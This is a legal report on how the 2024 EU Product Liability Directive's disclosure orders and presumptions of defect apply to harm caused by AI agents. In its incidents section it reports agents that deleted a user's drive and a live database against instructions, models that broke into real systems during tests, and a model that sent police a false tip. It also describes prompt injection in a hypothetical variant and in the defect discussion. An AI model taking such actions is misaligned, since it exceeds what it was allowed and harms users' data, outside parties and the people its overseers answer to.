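# Disclosure orders and presumptions of defect in EU product liability, applied to harm by AI agents

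## Product liability, its problem of proof, and AI agents

Product liability law determines when the maker or seller of a product has to pay for harm the product causes. In the European Union, it has been based for four decades on Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive). The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), or the 2024 Directive, replaces it for products launched from 9 December 2026. The new law lists software among products, so it covers AI agents, meaning software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools such as files, browsers, payments or devices.

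The reform also changes the rules of evidence. A court can order a defendant to hand over relevant evidence, and in certain cases it must presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, until the defendant shows otherwise. No court has yet applied these rules to an AI agent, so any account of how they would work on one rests on argument and inference.

### What a claimant has to prove

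Liability under both directives is strict, meaning that the manufacturer pays for damage from a defective product even if nobody was careless. If a kettle's handle comes off and someone is scalded, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that its factory was well run. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian software firms, also uses the example of kettles, writing that whoever sells an app will be liable for it as kettle makers already are for their products.

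Even under strict liability, Article 10(1) of the 2024 Directive requires the claimant to prove the damage, the defect, and the causal link between them. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, a summary of the reform's passage, lists the same three items and adds that the claimant need not prove negligence. Damage is usually easy to prove, though only certain kinds of harm count. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant must show that this defect, and not just the product, caused the damage, because a kettle with no defect can also scald someone.

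In a fault-based claim, the injured person would have to show that the firm breached a duty of care. Strict liability removes that requirement, but she still has to find out what was wrong with the product. If a kettle's handle breaks, the owner still has the kettle, and an engineer can examine it. For anything complicated, the maker holds the design files, test results and complaints from other customers.

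Less tangible failures may leave nothing to inspect. In *Sanofi Pasteur*, a 2017 case before the EU's Court of Justice, a man had developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research neither confirmed nor excluded a connection. The Court allowed national judges to decide case by case whether to infer a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as a short interval between injection and illness. It also held that the 1985 Directive ruled out any fixed rule, including one set by legislation, under which certain facts would always establish the link.

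The 1985 Directive also gave claimants no way to obtain the manufacturer's documents. In the 2024 Directive's table matching old articles to new ones, the duty to prove defect, damage and the causal link between them comes from Article 4 of the old law, but the articles on disclosure and presumptions have no predecessor. Claimants therefore depended on national procedure. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of the member states, reports that in some of them parties traditionally had little access to each other's documents. An expert report on a software failure can also easily cost more than a modest claim is worth, so a sensible person with a good case may never bring it.

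### Presumptions and reversed burdens

A rebuttable presumption requires a court to treat one fact as established once a party has shown another, unless the opponent disproves the presumed fact. Many legal systems, for example, presume that a person who has been missing for long enough is dead. A family that cannot prove the death can then establish it by proving the absence. Evidence that the person is alive rebuts the presumption.

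A reversed burden of proof goes further, because the claimant proves nothing on the point in question and the defendant has to disprove it from the start. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) report in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that Denmark's draft law would make a distributor liable for product damage unless it could demonstrate that it was not at fault. The injured person would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, as Reed Smith note, but would not have to produce evidence of the distributor's carelessness.

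A presumption also differs from the kind of inference that the Court permitted in *Sanofi Pasteur*. Judges may differ on whether to draw an inference from the same facts, but they must all apply a presumption once its conditions are met.

The 2024 Directive uses presumptions and leaves the basic burden where it was. A court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that the law requires it to disclose;
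- the claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage she suffered;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage, during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances.

A court must presume the causal link where the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with that defect. In very complex cases, if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or a causal link, is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. National law sets how sure a court must be before it treats a fact as proved.

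So each presumption requires the claimant to establish some fact first. Whether the rules help a person harmed by an agent depends largely on whether she can establish it, which depends on which records exist and who has them.

### The parts of an agent and who holds their records

An AI agent looks like one program to its user, but it is made of several parts, often from different firms. The table shows a typical arrangement for an agent that one firm (the vendor) sells under its own name and that runs on a model made by another (the model developer). Products differ, and a vendor that makes its own model fills both roles.

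| Part | What it does | Records that bear on a claim | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Takes in the task and the results so far, and produces the next action | Training records, safety tests, history of versions | Model developer |
| Instructions | Standing text from the vendor sets the agent's role and limits; the user's request sets the task | The standing text in force that day; the request as typed | Vendor for the standing text; user, vendor or both for the request |
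| Controlling software | Passes text to the model, runs the actions it produces, and can pause to ask for approval | Source code, release tests, bug reports | Vendor |
| Tools | Carry out an action: delete a file, load a page, pay a bill, switch a device | Logs of what happened at the receiving end | User's computer, bank, website, device maker |
| Permissions | Fix what the agent may do, and what it may do without asking | Default settings, consent screens, the user's own changes | Vendor for the defaults; user's device or account for the changes |
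| Trace | Stores one run: instructions, model outputs, tool calls and results | The trace itself | Vendor, user's computer, in part the model developer, or nobody |

The trace is the closest equivalent to the broken kettle as evidence for an expert to examine. It can show that the agent listed a folder, treated its contents as temporary files and issued a delete command, and whether the software asked for approval first. Unlike a kettle, a trace exists only if somebody designed the product to keep one and nobody has since erased it.

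Without a trace of the agent's run, the claimant has little other evidence. If a kettle had injured her, she could buy another of the same make and test the handle. Running the agent again on the same request may well produce a different series of actions, because models usually generate their output with an element of chance and the developer may have replaced the version in the meantime. One harmless rerun therefore proves little about the run that did the damage. Even a complete trace, which records the action the model produced at each step, may leave open whether the fault lay in the model, in the vendor's standing instructions or in a tool that returned misleading results.

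The split between firms also affects disclosure, because Article 9 of the 2024 Directive covers only evidence at the disposal of a party to the case. A vendor may never have seen the developer's safety tests, and the developer may have seen only the text that passed through its servers, not what then happened on the user's disk. A claimant may therefore sue a firm that knows little more than she does about why the agent acted as it did.

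### From two proposals to one law

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed both the law that became the 2024 Directive and the AI Liability Directive (the withdrawn proposal). The withdrawn proposal would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

The product liability proposal moved at an ordinary pace. According to the European Parliament, the Council, which represents the national governments, reached its position in June 2023, and political agreement followed on 14 December 2023. Parliament voted in March 2024 and the Council in October. The text was signed on 23 October 2024 and appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 18 November. The final text omits some of what Parliament had asked for, such as a rule refusing compensation for lost private data worth less than €1,000.

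The Commission withdrew the other proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed a member of the European Parliament about the gaps that the withdrawal left. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in late October 2026 that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back. For now, anyone suing over an AI agent on the basis of fault has to rely on national law.

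A correction of 7 May 2026 closed a one-day gap between the 1985 and 2024 Directives. The 2024 Directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 Directive continued to apply only to products placed on the market before that date. Neither would have covered a product placed on the market on 9 December itself. The corrected wording applies the 2024 Directive to products placed on the market "after 8 December 2026".

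The date matters for software because lawyers disputed whether the 1985 Directive covered it. "Placing on the market" means the first supply of a product on the EU market in the course of business, paid or free. If an agent went on sale in October 2026 and is updated every week, the text does not specify whether a copy that a user first downloads in 2027 counts as newly placed on the market. A substantial modification, meaning a change large enough that the law treats the result as a new product, could also bring an older agent under the new rules. Vendors and claimants will probably litigate both points.

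### Which states have their laws in place

A directive binds the member states, which must each write it into national law, in this case by 9 December 2026. They have little freedom over the substance, because Article 3 of the 2024 Directive forbids stricter or more lenient national rules unless the Directive allows them.

Many member states are going to be late in transposing the directive. In August 2026, a Reed Smith survey found that three had finished (Hungary, whose parliament passed its law in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia, which followed in the summer of 2026). Twelve more had drafts (Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden). Seven had taken first steps but had not published a draft (Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania). The survey found no public progress in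 Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany has since joined the states that are ready. In February, the Bundesregierung, the federal government, introduced its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) as the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. According to Januschewsky, the Bundestag, the German parliament, passed the act on 8 October 2026, and it appeared in the federal gazette on 27 October. The act expressly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

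Austria is further behind. The justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October and the consultation closed on 12 November, but on 4 December Januschewsky found no government bill on parliament's website. In the Netherlands, a bill was still before the lower house in early September, when the house received the government's answers to a committee's questions (Nederlandse regering, *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, 2026).

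### What a claimant can do in a late state

If an agent harms someone in a state that has missed the deadline for putting the 2024 Directive into national law, the injured person cannot simply invoke the Directive against the vendor. In *Faccini Dori* (1994), the Court of Justice held that an unimplemented directive creates no obligations between private parties. Because the vendor is a private party, the claim has to rest on existing national law.

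She can, however, ask the court to interpret that law in light of the directive. Since *Marleasing* (1990), national courts have had to interpret their own law, as far as possible, to achieve the result a directive requires, even in a dispute between private parties. This duty applies in full once the transposition deadline passes, but not where the wording of the national law rules out such a reading. Austria's 1988 act, for instance, defines a product as a movable physical thing, and a judge would have to strain those words badly to include an agent that the user downloaded.

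The rules on evidence look more promising. Most codes of procedure already let a judge order a party to produce documents, and a court could use that power as broadly as the 2024 Directive requires. Presumptions are harder to create by interpretation, though judges who weigh evidence freely might reach similar results by inference. The limit that *Sanofi Pasteur* set on fixed rules came from the 1985 Directive, which does not govern products launched after 8 December 2026, so the limit should not apply to them. No court has yet ruled on these questions.

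Where interpretation fails, the claimant can sue the state. *Francovich* (1991) established that a state must compensate people for its failure to implement a directive if the directive was meant to give them rights, the content of those rights is clear from its text, and the failure caused their loss. In *Dillenkofer* (1996), German holidaymakers had lost money when their tour operators went bankrupt, before Germany had implemented a directive that would have protected them. The Court held that taking no steps to implement a directive by its deadline was in itself a serious enough breach. A person harmed by an agent would find the third condition, causation, difficult to meet because she would have to show that she would have won against the vendor under the 2024 Directive. She would therefore still have to argue about defect and causation, in a second lawsuit and possibly without the vendor's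 records.

The Commission can also act against states that miss the deadline. It begins with a letter of formal notice, which gives a government two months to reply. It sent such letters over several other directives in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). This puts pressure on governments but does not compensate the person who lost her files. She can also still bring claims in contract or for fault under national law. It is probably sensible for vendors to prepare as if the new rules already applied, as Januschewsky recommends to Austrian firms.

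### A hypothetical case

This report uses the following hypothetical case from here on, with its facts unchanged. In January 2027, a consumer in Germany installs a newly launched desktop agent. A Dutch vendor sells the agent under its own name, and the agent runs on a US developer's model. The consumer asks the agent to free up disk space, and it deletes her family photos and their backup. A data recovery firm restores the photos for €1,500.

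Two variants change the harm. In variant B, the agent switches off the connected heating in her house during a frost, a pipe bursts, and the repair costs €12,000. In variant C, the agent reads hidden text on a web page, treats it as an instruction, and transfers €9,000 from her account to a stranger. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

German law would normally govern her claim, because under the EU's Rome II Regulation a product liability claim generally follows the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was on sale there. If she sues in Germany, it should therefore make little difference whether the Netherlands has passed its own act. If she sued in the vendor's home country, the Netherlands, the German presumptions would still apply, because Rome II treats them as part of the governing law. But the Dutch court would follow its own procedure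 on disclosure.

The three things she has to prove differ greatly in difficulty. The invoice from the recovery firm shows the damage, and she can probably show from the state of her disk that the agent deleted the photos. But she cannot see why it deleted them. The model may have mistaken the photo folder for clutter, the vendor may have left out a request for approval before deletions, or she may have ticked a box that let the agent delete anything. Only some of these explanations point to a defect, and she needs one that does. The case leaves open whether anyone kept a trace of the run.

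In variant B, the maker of the heating controls also has records, and its logs may show when the command to switch off arrived and from where. In variant C, the bank's records will show the payment clearly, but the web page may have changed or vanished by the time anyone looks. Even complete evidence would not make the firm that sells the agent under its own brand liable without fault in variant C, because, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) observes, that liability covers harm to people but not lost money.

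## Which harms by agents are covered, and which firms answer for them

Many accidents involving AI agents do not meet all the basic conditions for a claim under the 2024 Directive, so a claim can fail before anyone argues about defect or evidence. A product must have caused the harm, and that product must have come onto the EU market or into use there after 8 December 2026. The claimant must be an individual, not a company. Her loss must be of a kind the law lists, and she must sue a firm the law makes liable.

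### Software is a product, information is not

The Directive does not define software. Its recitals, the numbered explanations that come before the articles, guide courts in interpreting it. Under recital 13, software is a product whether it sits on a device, runs over a network or reaches the customer as an online service, and the examples include AI systems. So a vendor whose agent runs entirely on remote servers cannot escape the Directive by arguing that it sells a service. Germany's government also left the word undefined so that the law would stay open to new technology, according to its explanatory notes in the Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/4297*.

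Recital 13 also states that information is not a product, which excludes the content of e-books and media files, and even bare source code. This matches the result in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had printed a herbal expert's advice to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher.

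The Court rejected strict liability because a defect has to lie in the product's own characteristics, and the advice concerned horseradish, not the newspaper that carried it. The Court also treated the advice as a service, which the 1985 Directive did not cover. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault.

Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, applied *Krone* to chatbots in an April 2026 expert opinion for the German parliament on the federal government's bill. He concedes that the Court's argument about services is weaker now that the 2024 Directive covers some digital services. But he concludes from recital 13 that product liability still does not apply if a chatbot gives badly wrong medical advice and the user falls ill. He approves of this result because claims over what someone communicates require a court to weigh freedom of information against other rights, and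 he thinks the test for a defective product is unsuited to that.

Schmidt-Kessel (2026), another expert at the same hearing, would allow liability in more cases. His *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* agrees that information is not itself a product, but argues that it can be a component of one. A firm that supplies faulty data for a product would then be liable as a component maker. Recital 17 gives this argument some support, since it treats the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as part of the product.

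His argument could go further. The newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake, whereas a chatbot produces its answer by running, so a wrong answer could count as a malfunction of the software itself. But that would leave very little of the exclusion for AI systems, and legislators wrote recital 13 three years after *Krone*. Wagner's reading seems the safer prediction for a chatbot that only gives answers.

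The exclusion should not apply when the agent itself takes the harmful action. In *Krone*, the reader decided to follow the advice and applied the horseradish herself, whereas in the hypothetical case the agent issued the delete command, so the harm came from the running of the software. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, draws a similar contrast on technical grounds: people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement, but an agent may turn the same error into an action that is hard to reverse.

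No court has drawn this line yet, and some products will fall close to it. If the agent lists the photos as "temporary files" and the user clicks to approve their deletion, the software still deletes them, so the vendor would struggle to argue that it only gave advice. If the agent only displays a command, and the user copies it into another program and runs it herself, she loses the same photos, but her claim looks much more like the one in the horseradish case.

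### Damage that counts, and damage that does not

Only natural persons can claim, although an insurer that has compensated someone may take over her claim. Article 6 covers these kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, which includes harm to mental health if medicine recognises it;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and things used only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work.

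Financial losses that follow from such damage, like wages lost after an injury, also count. Small claims have become easier too. *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0* (Wagner, 2025) points out that the reform abolishes both the €500 that claimants had to bear themselves for damaged property and the states' power to cap a manufacturer's total liability.

A laptop that its owner uses for both work and private life counts as protected property, and according to the Bundestag document, it does not matter what she was using it for when the damage occurred. But recital 22 excludes data from compensation if it has any professional use, which the legislators justified as a way to avoid too many lawsuits. The owner can therefore claim for the laptop if an agent ruins it, but not for a deleted spreadsheet in which she keeps both household and freelance accounts.

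Schmidt-Kessel disagrees and would still protect data whose professional use is only minor. The wording of Article 6 might just allow this, but recital 22 excludes data used for work "even if not exclusively so", and the German government's notes follow the recital. Schmidt-Kessel also observes that professional use includes work as an employee, so a teacher's lesson plans on a home computer would not be protected. Neither the article nor the recital settles whether one work document affects the protection of the other files in its folder. It would be sensible to judge each file separately.

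On Schmidt-Kessel's reading, the law covers damage to existing data but does not make a firm liable for generating bad data. An agent that overwrites last year's correct tax figures has therefore corrupted data, but one that enters wrong figures in a new tax form has not.

Recital 24 excludes pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination unless they come with a type of damage the directive lists. If an agent sends someone's medical file to a stranger, or rejects her rental application because of her ethnic origin, she has to rely on other laws. Wagner expected the withdrawn proposal to matter most in these areas.

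### The hypothetical case and its variants

She can recover the €1,500 cost of restoring the photos if the agent was defective and she used the photos only privately. Recital 20 mentions the cost of restoring deleted files. If she could have downloaded copies for free from an online backup, she would have no financial loss and so nothing to claim.

A vendor could owe her less for photos that are gone forever than for photos that a specialist can restore. In his opinion on the federal government's bill, Wagner expects claims over private data to stay small in Germany, where she could recover the cost of a replacement but nothing for sentimental value. A photo of a child's first birthday, unlike an e-book, has no replacement price.

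The burst pipe in variant B is damage to property, so Article 6 covers the €12,000 repair. It would do so even if she also worked from home, because the exclusion for work property applies only to property used exclusively for work. The article also excludes damage to a product caused by its own defective component. If the maker of the heating controls had built the agent into them, she could not claim for damage to the controls, but she could still claim for the pipe.

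Variant C is not covered, because she lost money without any injury, property damage or lost data. She might argue that her account balance is data and that the agent corrupted it, but the bank's records accurately show the transfer. She also cannot count on the bank to reimburse her. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear such losses themselves.

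The result might be different if the agent had deleted the only file containing the key to €9,000 in cryptocurrency. That would be destruction of private data, and Article 6 covers all material losses that result from it. She would have an arguable claim for the same sum, although a vendor would contest it.

### Agents launched before 9 December 2026

Whether the new rules cover a copy of an older agent downloaded in 2027 depends on whether "placing on the market" refers to a whole product line or to each copy. Schmidt-Kessel argues that it now means the launch of a product line, so an agent launched in October 2026 would stay under the 1985 Directive even for someone who first installs it in 2027. The European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), its handbook on EU product rules, instead applies the concept to each individual product. This works for physical goods such as kettles, but it is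 hard to apply to an online service, where no customer receives a separate copy.

The other way in for an older agent is a substantial modification. If product safety law sets a threshold for such a change, that threshold applies. Otherwise, Article 4(18) requires two things:

- the change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee;
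- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or raises the level of risk.

Schmidt-Kessel treats a higher risk as sufficient by itself, but the Directive joins the two requirements with "and".

An update that fixes a crash would not qualify as a substantial modification. An update that lets a file-tidying agent pay bills or control the heating probably would, since it gives the agent a new purpose and new ways to cause harm. Replacing the underlying model is harder to classify because the agent's purpose stays the same. A claimant would need evidence, perhaps from the vendor's own tests, that the agent now performs differently and more dangerously.

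If a vendor's risk assessment from October 2026 covered a plan to add payments, adding them in 2027 may not count as a substantial modification. The customer cannot know what the assessment covered without seeing it.

Recital 40 applies the same principles to changes from an AI system's continuous learning, and dates the modified product from when the change happens. Many agents do not keep training their model after release, but store notes about the user and earlier tasks. Whether that counts as learning is an open question. If the notes lead an agent to stop asking before it deletes files, the risk has risen just as it would after retraining. The vendor could reply that it foresaw in its risk assessment that the agent would adapt. A court would then have to decide whether foreseeing adaptation in general is enough, or whether the vendor had to foresee this particular change. The court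 might also have to date a change that happened gradually over several months.

### The vendor, the model developer and other defendants

Wagner summarises the reform as making liability follow control. In a self-driving car, the manufacturer's software decides how to drive, so responsibility should shift from the driver to the manufacturer. Similarly, an agent's user sets the task but has much less influence over how the software carries it out. The 2024 Directive therefore targets the firms that make and supply products, and a deployer does not become liable just by using an agent.

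An agent's vendor is the obvious defendant. Article 4 defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, has it made, or puts their name on the product to present themselves as its maker. A shop that sells someone else's agent under its own brand is therefore as liable as the firm that wrote the code.

The model developer can be liable as the manufacturer of a component. A component can be software or a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. A model that the agent reaches over the internet should count as one or the other. The claimant has to show that the model was defective and made the agent defective. If the model behaved reasonably but the vendor's standing instructions were to delete anything over a certain size, only the vendor is liable. If both firms are liable, the claimant can claim the full amount from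 either and leave them to divide it.

When a manufacturer is based outside the Union, Article 8 also makes the importer and the authorised representative within the Union liable. An authorised representative is a person or firm with a written mandate to act for the manufacturer. If there is neither, the claimant can turn to a fulfilment service provider, a firm that does at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. These roles come from the trade in physical goods, whereas a model used over the internet does not need warehousing, for example.

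This matters little in the hypothetical case, because the customer can already sue the Dutch vendor in the EU. It would matter more if the vendor were American and sold the agent from its own website. There might be no importer, and an authorised representative exists only if the vendor has appointed one. The customer could still sue the American vendor, but might have to enforce the judgment in the United States. Wagner's opinion on the German government's bill mentions doubts about whether representatives, who often act for many foreign manufacturers, could pay damages, and he suggests compulsory insurance.

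An app store can also be liable, but only if two conditions are met. It must have given the average consumer the impression that it supplied the agent itself or that the seller acted under its control. It must also have failed to name a liable firm in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

Anyone who substantially modifies an agent without the original manufacturer's consent, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also becomes a manufacturer. A reseller would become one by removing the agent's request for approval before it deletes files. A consumer who does the same to her own copy would not, because she is not acting commercially. A company that does it for its own operations might, since putting a product into service includes its first commercial use. The company could then be liable to a customer whose files the altered agent deletes.

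### Tools that the user connects

Agents usually reach calendars, shops and household devices through connectors, small programs that often come from other firms. The vendor's liability for a faulty connector depends on whether it supplied the connector or consented to its use. Under recital 18, a manufacturer takes responsibility for a component if it presents the component as part of its product. It does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting a component.

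The vendor is therefore responsible for a connector that comes installed with the agent, but not for one that the user finds on a forum and adds herself. A catalogue of approved connectors falls in between. Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television that the maker presents as including a video app. The maker is liable for the app even if the buyer has to download it from another company's website. A vendor that advertises its agent as able to run the heating, and checks each connector before listing it, seems to be in a similar position, although it will call the catalogue a set of recommendations.

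In variant B, a faulty connector might have turned a command for frost protection into "off". If the vendor had not consented to the connector, the homeowner could hold only the connector's maker liable for the connector's defect, and only if the connector was itself a product, according to the Bundestag document. The vendor may still be liable for a defect in its own agent. Schmidt-Kessel notes that a product's safety includes how it handles the foreseeable effects of services connected to it.

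### Free and open-source software

The 2024 Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting code in a public repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market. If a volunteer publishes an agent this way and it deletes a stranger's photos, the stranger has no product liability claim against the volunteer. If a vendor builds the volunteer's code into a commercial agent, the vendor, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that code.

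This exception covers only some software offered free of charge. Under recital 14, software is commercial if the supplier charges for it, or takes personal data in return and uses them for more than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. The recital also describes open-source software as software whose code people can freely use, modify and redistribute. A model whose parameters are published under a restrictive licence may not meet that description, and a company that publishes them to promote its paid services may well be acting commercially.

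Some users assemble an agent themselves, for example from a commercial model and controlling software written by a volunteer. If the model counts as a product and a defect in it causes the damage, its developer can be liable. If the defect is in the volunteer's code, there may be nobody to sue under this law.

### Incidents from 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 a Greek photographer told the technology site The Register that Google's coding agent Antigravity had wiped an entire drive on his computer after he asked it to clear a cache, a store of temporary files. He had copies of most of what he lost. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live company database that the software investor Jason Lemkin was using, although he had told it to make no changes. He later restored the records.

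Models from several laboratories have also entered outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar incidents at Meta and Google.

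In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further unintended actions on real websites. In one, from July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam.

All these products and tests predate the new rules, and much of the harm occurred outside the EU. The table therefore shows whether the same kind of harm would be covered if it happened in the EU in 2027 and involved a defective agent launched that year.

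| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Private files on the photographer's drive | Yes | Destruction of private data, though files with a free backup cause no financial loss |
| Files on the same drive that he used for work | No | Any professional use excludes data |
| Deleted company database | No | A company cannot claim, and the data were professional |
| Companies' systems entered during tests | No | The victims were companies, and a model under test may not be on the market |
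| A private person's files, if the malicious package had destroyed them | Uncertain | The damage would qualify, but the test may not |
| False tip to the police | No | No injury, damaged property or lost data, only wasted time |

Only the photographer's private files are clearly covered, and he had copies of most of his files. The database incident and the break-ins attracted far more attention, but they harmed businesses, and the 2024 Directive leaves such harm to contract and to national law on fault.

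### Harm during testing

The hardest question about tests is whether the developer would be liable for harm caused by the malicious package. Suppose a student in Lyon had installed it and lost her family photos. Article 6 would cover the loss, but the developer could avoid liability under Article 11(1)(a) by proving that it had neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service.

The developer of an unreleased model could easily show that it had not placed the model on the market, because that requires supplying it to someone for distribution, consumption or use. Whether the developer had put the model into service is less clear. Putting into service means the first commercial use in the Union of a product that was not on the market before, and the legislators had products such as lifts and medical devices in mind. Schmidt-Kessel understands the term as the manufacturer's own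 first use, and cites the *Veedfald* case of 2001. In that case, a Danish hospital prepared a donor kidney for transplant with a defective fluid, which made the kidney unusable. The fluid had never been on sale, but the Court of Justice did not let its maker escape liability on that ground.

By analogy, a laboratory in Paris that uses an unreleased agent on its own code has probably put it into service. It is more doubtful that a safety test counts, because the laboratory is still finding out whether the agent is fit to use. The laboratory's argument is even stronger if the test runs on servers in California, because the first use was then outside the Union, even though the student lost her photos inside it. This gap has contributed to calls for a law that covers testing.

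The answer could differ for a model already on sale, as Haiku 4.5 was when it sent the false tip. If placing on the market means launching a product line, as Schmidt-Kessel argues, the developer has already placed the model on the market and cannot rely on this defence just because the harmful run was internal. If each copy counts separately, the developer can argue that the copy under test never left the laboratory. The German government's draft tended to favour the developer, because its test was whether the manufacturer had chosen to release the product into circulation. Schmidt-Kessel objected that this departed from the Directive, and only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

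## When an agent is defective, and when its malfunction is obvious

Under Article 7 of the 2024 Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent can therefore delete someone's photos without being defective. Recital 30 separates safety from fitness for use. If an agent sorts files so badly that its owner stops using it, she may have a claim under her contract, but the agent is defective under the Directive only if it endangers people, property or data.

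*All Agents Created Equal?*, an article on how liability rules affect the choice of software methods, similarly distinguishes the correctness that software engineers aim for from the legal idea of a defect. An agent that erases files without asking may meet its specification and still be unsafe, while one that misnames folders is incorrect but usually harmless.

### The safety that the public may expect

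The test concerns the expectations of the public at large, not those of the injured person. A programmer who knows how often agents go wrong therefore gets the same protection as someone who trusts them completely. The word "entitled" also leaves the decision to the court, so a poll showing that most people expect agents to lose files now and then would not settle the matter. Koch likewise takes legitimate safety expectations as the benchmark in *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime*.

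Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use. Under recital 31, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. The equivalent for an agent is probably a user approving the fortieth request of the day without reading it. Syed and colleagues list such "approval fatigue" among the problems of agents that rely on human checks. A court may therefore give little weight to a vendor's only safeguard if it is one more identical request for approval.

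A line under the chat box warning that AI makes mistakes will do little to protect the vendor from liability. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. But the way a vendor presents its agent still affects how much safety people may expect. If it advertises that users can leave the agent running overnight, they may expect more safety than they would from an agent sold as an experiment.

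Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products on the agent, such as those in a smart home (recital 32). A vendor that lets its agent control the heating should allow for delayed temperature readings from the thermostat. If the vendor sells the agent specifically to protect the house from frost, a failure to do so counts towards a finding of defect, as it would for a smoke alarm that doesn't sound during a fire.

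Poor cybersecurity can also make a product defective. For agents, the main candidate for such a defect is vulnerability to prompt injection because, as Syed and colleagues explain, current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text they read. Their survey cites a test of 30 agents with access to tools, in which an agent running on GPT-4, now an old model, followed planted instructions in about a quarter of cases.

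A court normally judges a product's safety as of its launch, but if the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, the relevant date is when that control ends. Being able to supply updates is enough to count as control. The German government concludes in its notes on the German bill that if control continues until the damage occurs, the relevant date is that of the damage. A court could therefore judge an agent launched in 2027 by the safety that people may expect in 2029, if the vendor can still update it then.

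Under Article 7(3), a court cannot find a product defective solely because a better product or update exists. If the vendor adds an undo button in March, it has not admitted that the January version was defective, but the claimant can still use the button as evidence that a safer design was possible. Similarly, a recall counts in the assessment but does not create a presumption of defect.

### Behaviour that nobody expected

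Recital 32 adds a rule for products that can learn or acquire new features after sale. People may legitimately expect software to prevent hazardous behaviour, so a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

The recital could mean that the vendor is liable for any surprising and harmful action, or only that the vendor cannot use the surprise as an excuse, with the claimant still having to establish a defect. The second reading fits the articles better, because Article 7 treats the ability to learn as one circumstance among several, Article 10(1) leaves the burden of proof on the claimant, and a recital cannot override either. The German federal government also treats a capacity for unexpected behaviour as a factor in assessing a defect, not as proof of one.

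Even the narrow reading helps the woman who lost her photos, because the vendor could not defend itself merely by saying that nobody had predicted the model would mistake a photo folder for clutter.

It is less clear whether the rule covers an agent whose model stays the same after sale. When such an agent goes wrong, it has met a situation that its designers did not anticipate, which Syed and colleagues describe as typical of agents. The word "develop" suggests a change over time, but the reason behind the rule applies equally to both kinds of agent. A user cannot tell whether her agent behaved strangely because it had learned something or because nobody had tested it on a disk like hers.

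### One bad action or the overall record

Suppose an agent damages its user's files once in 100,000 tasks. If a million people each give it ten tasks a week, it causes about 100 accidents a week, and each user has roughly a one in 200 chance of damaged files each year. Lawyers disagree about whether such an agent is defective, because they disagree about what to compare it with.

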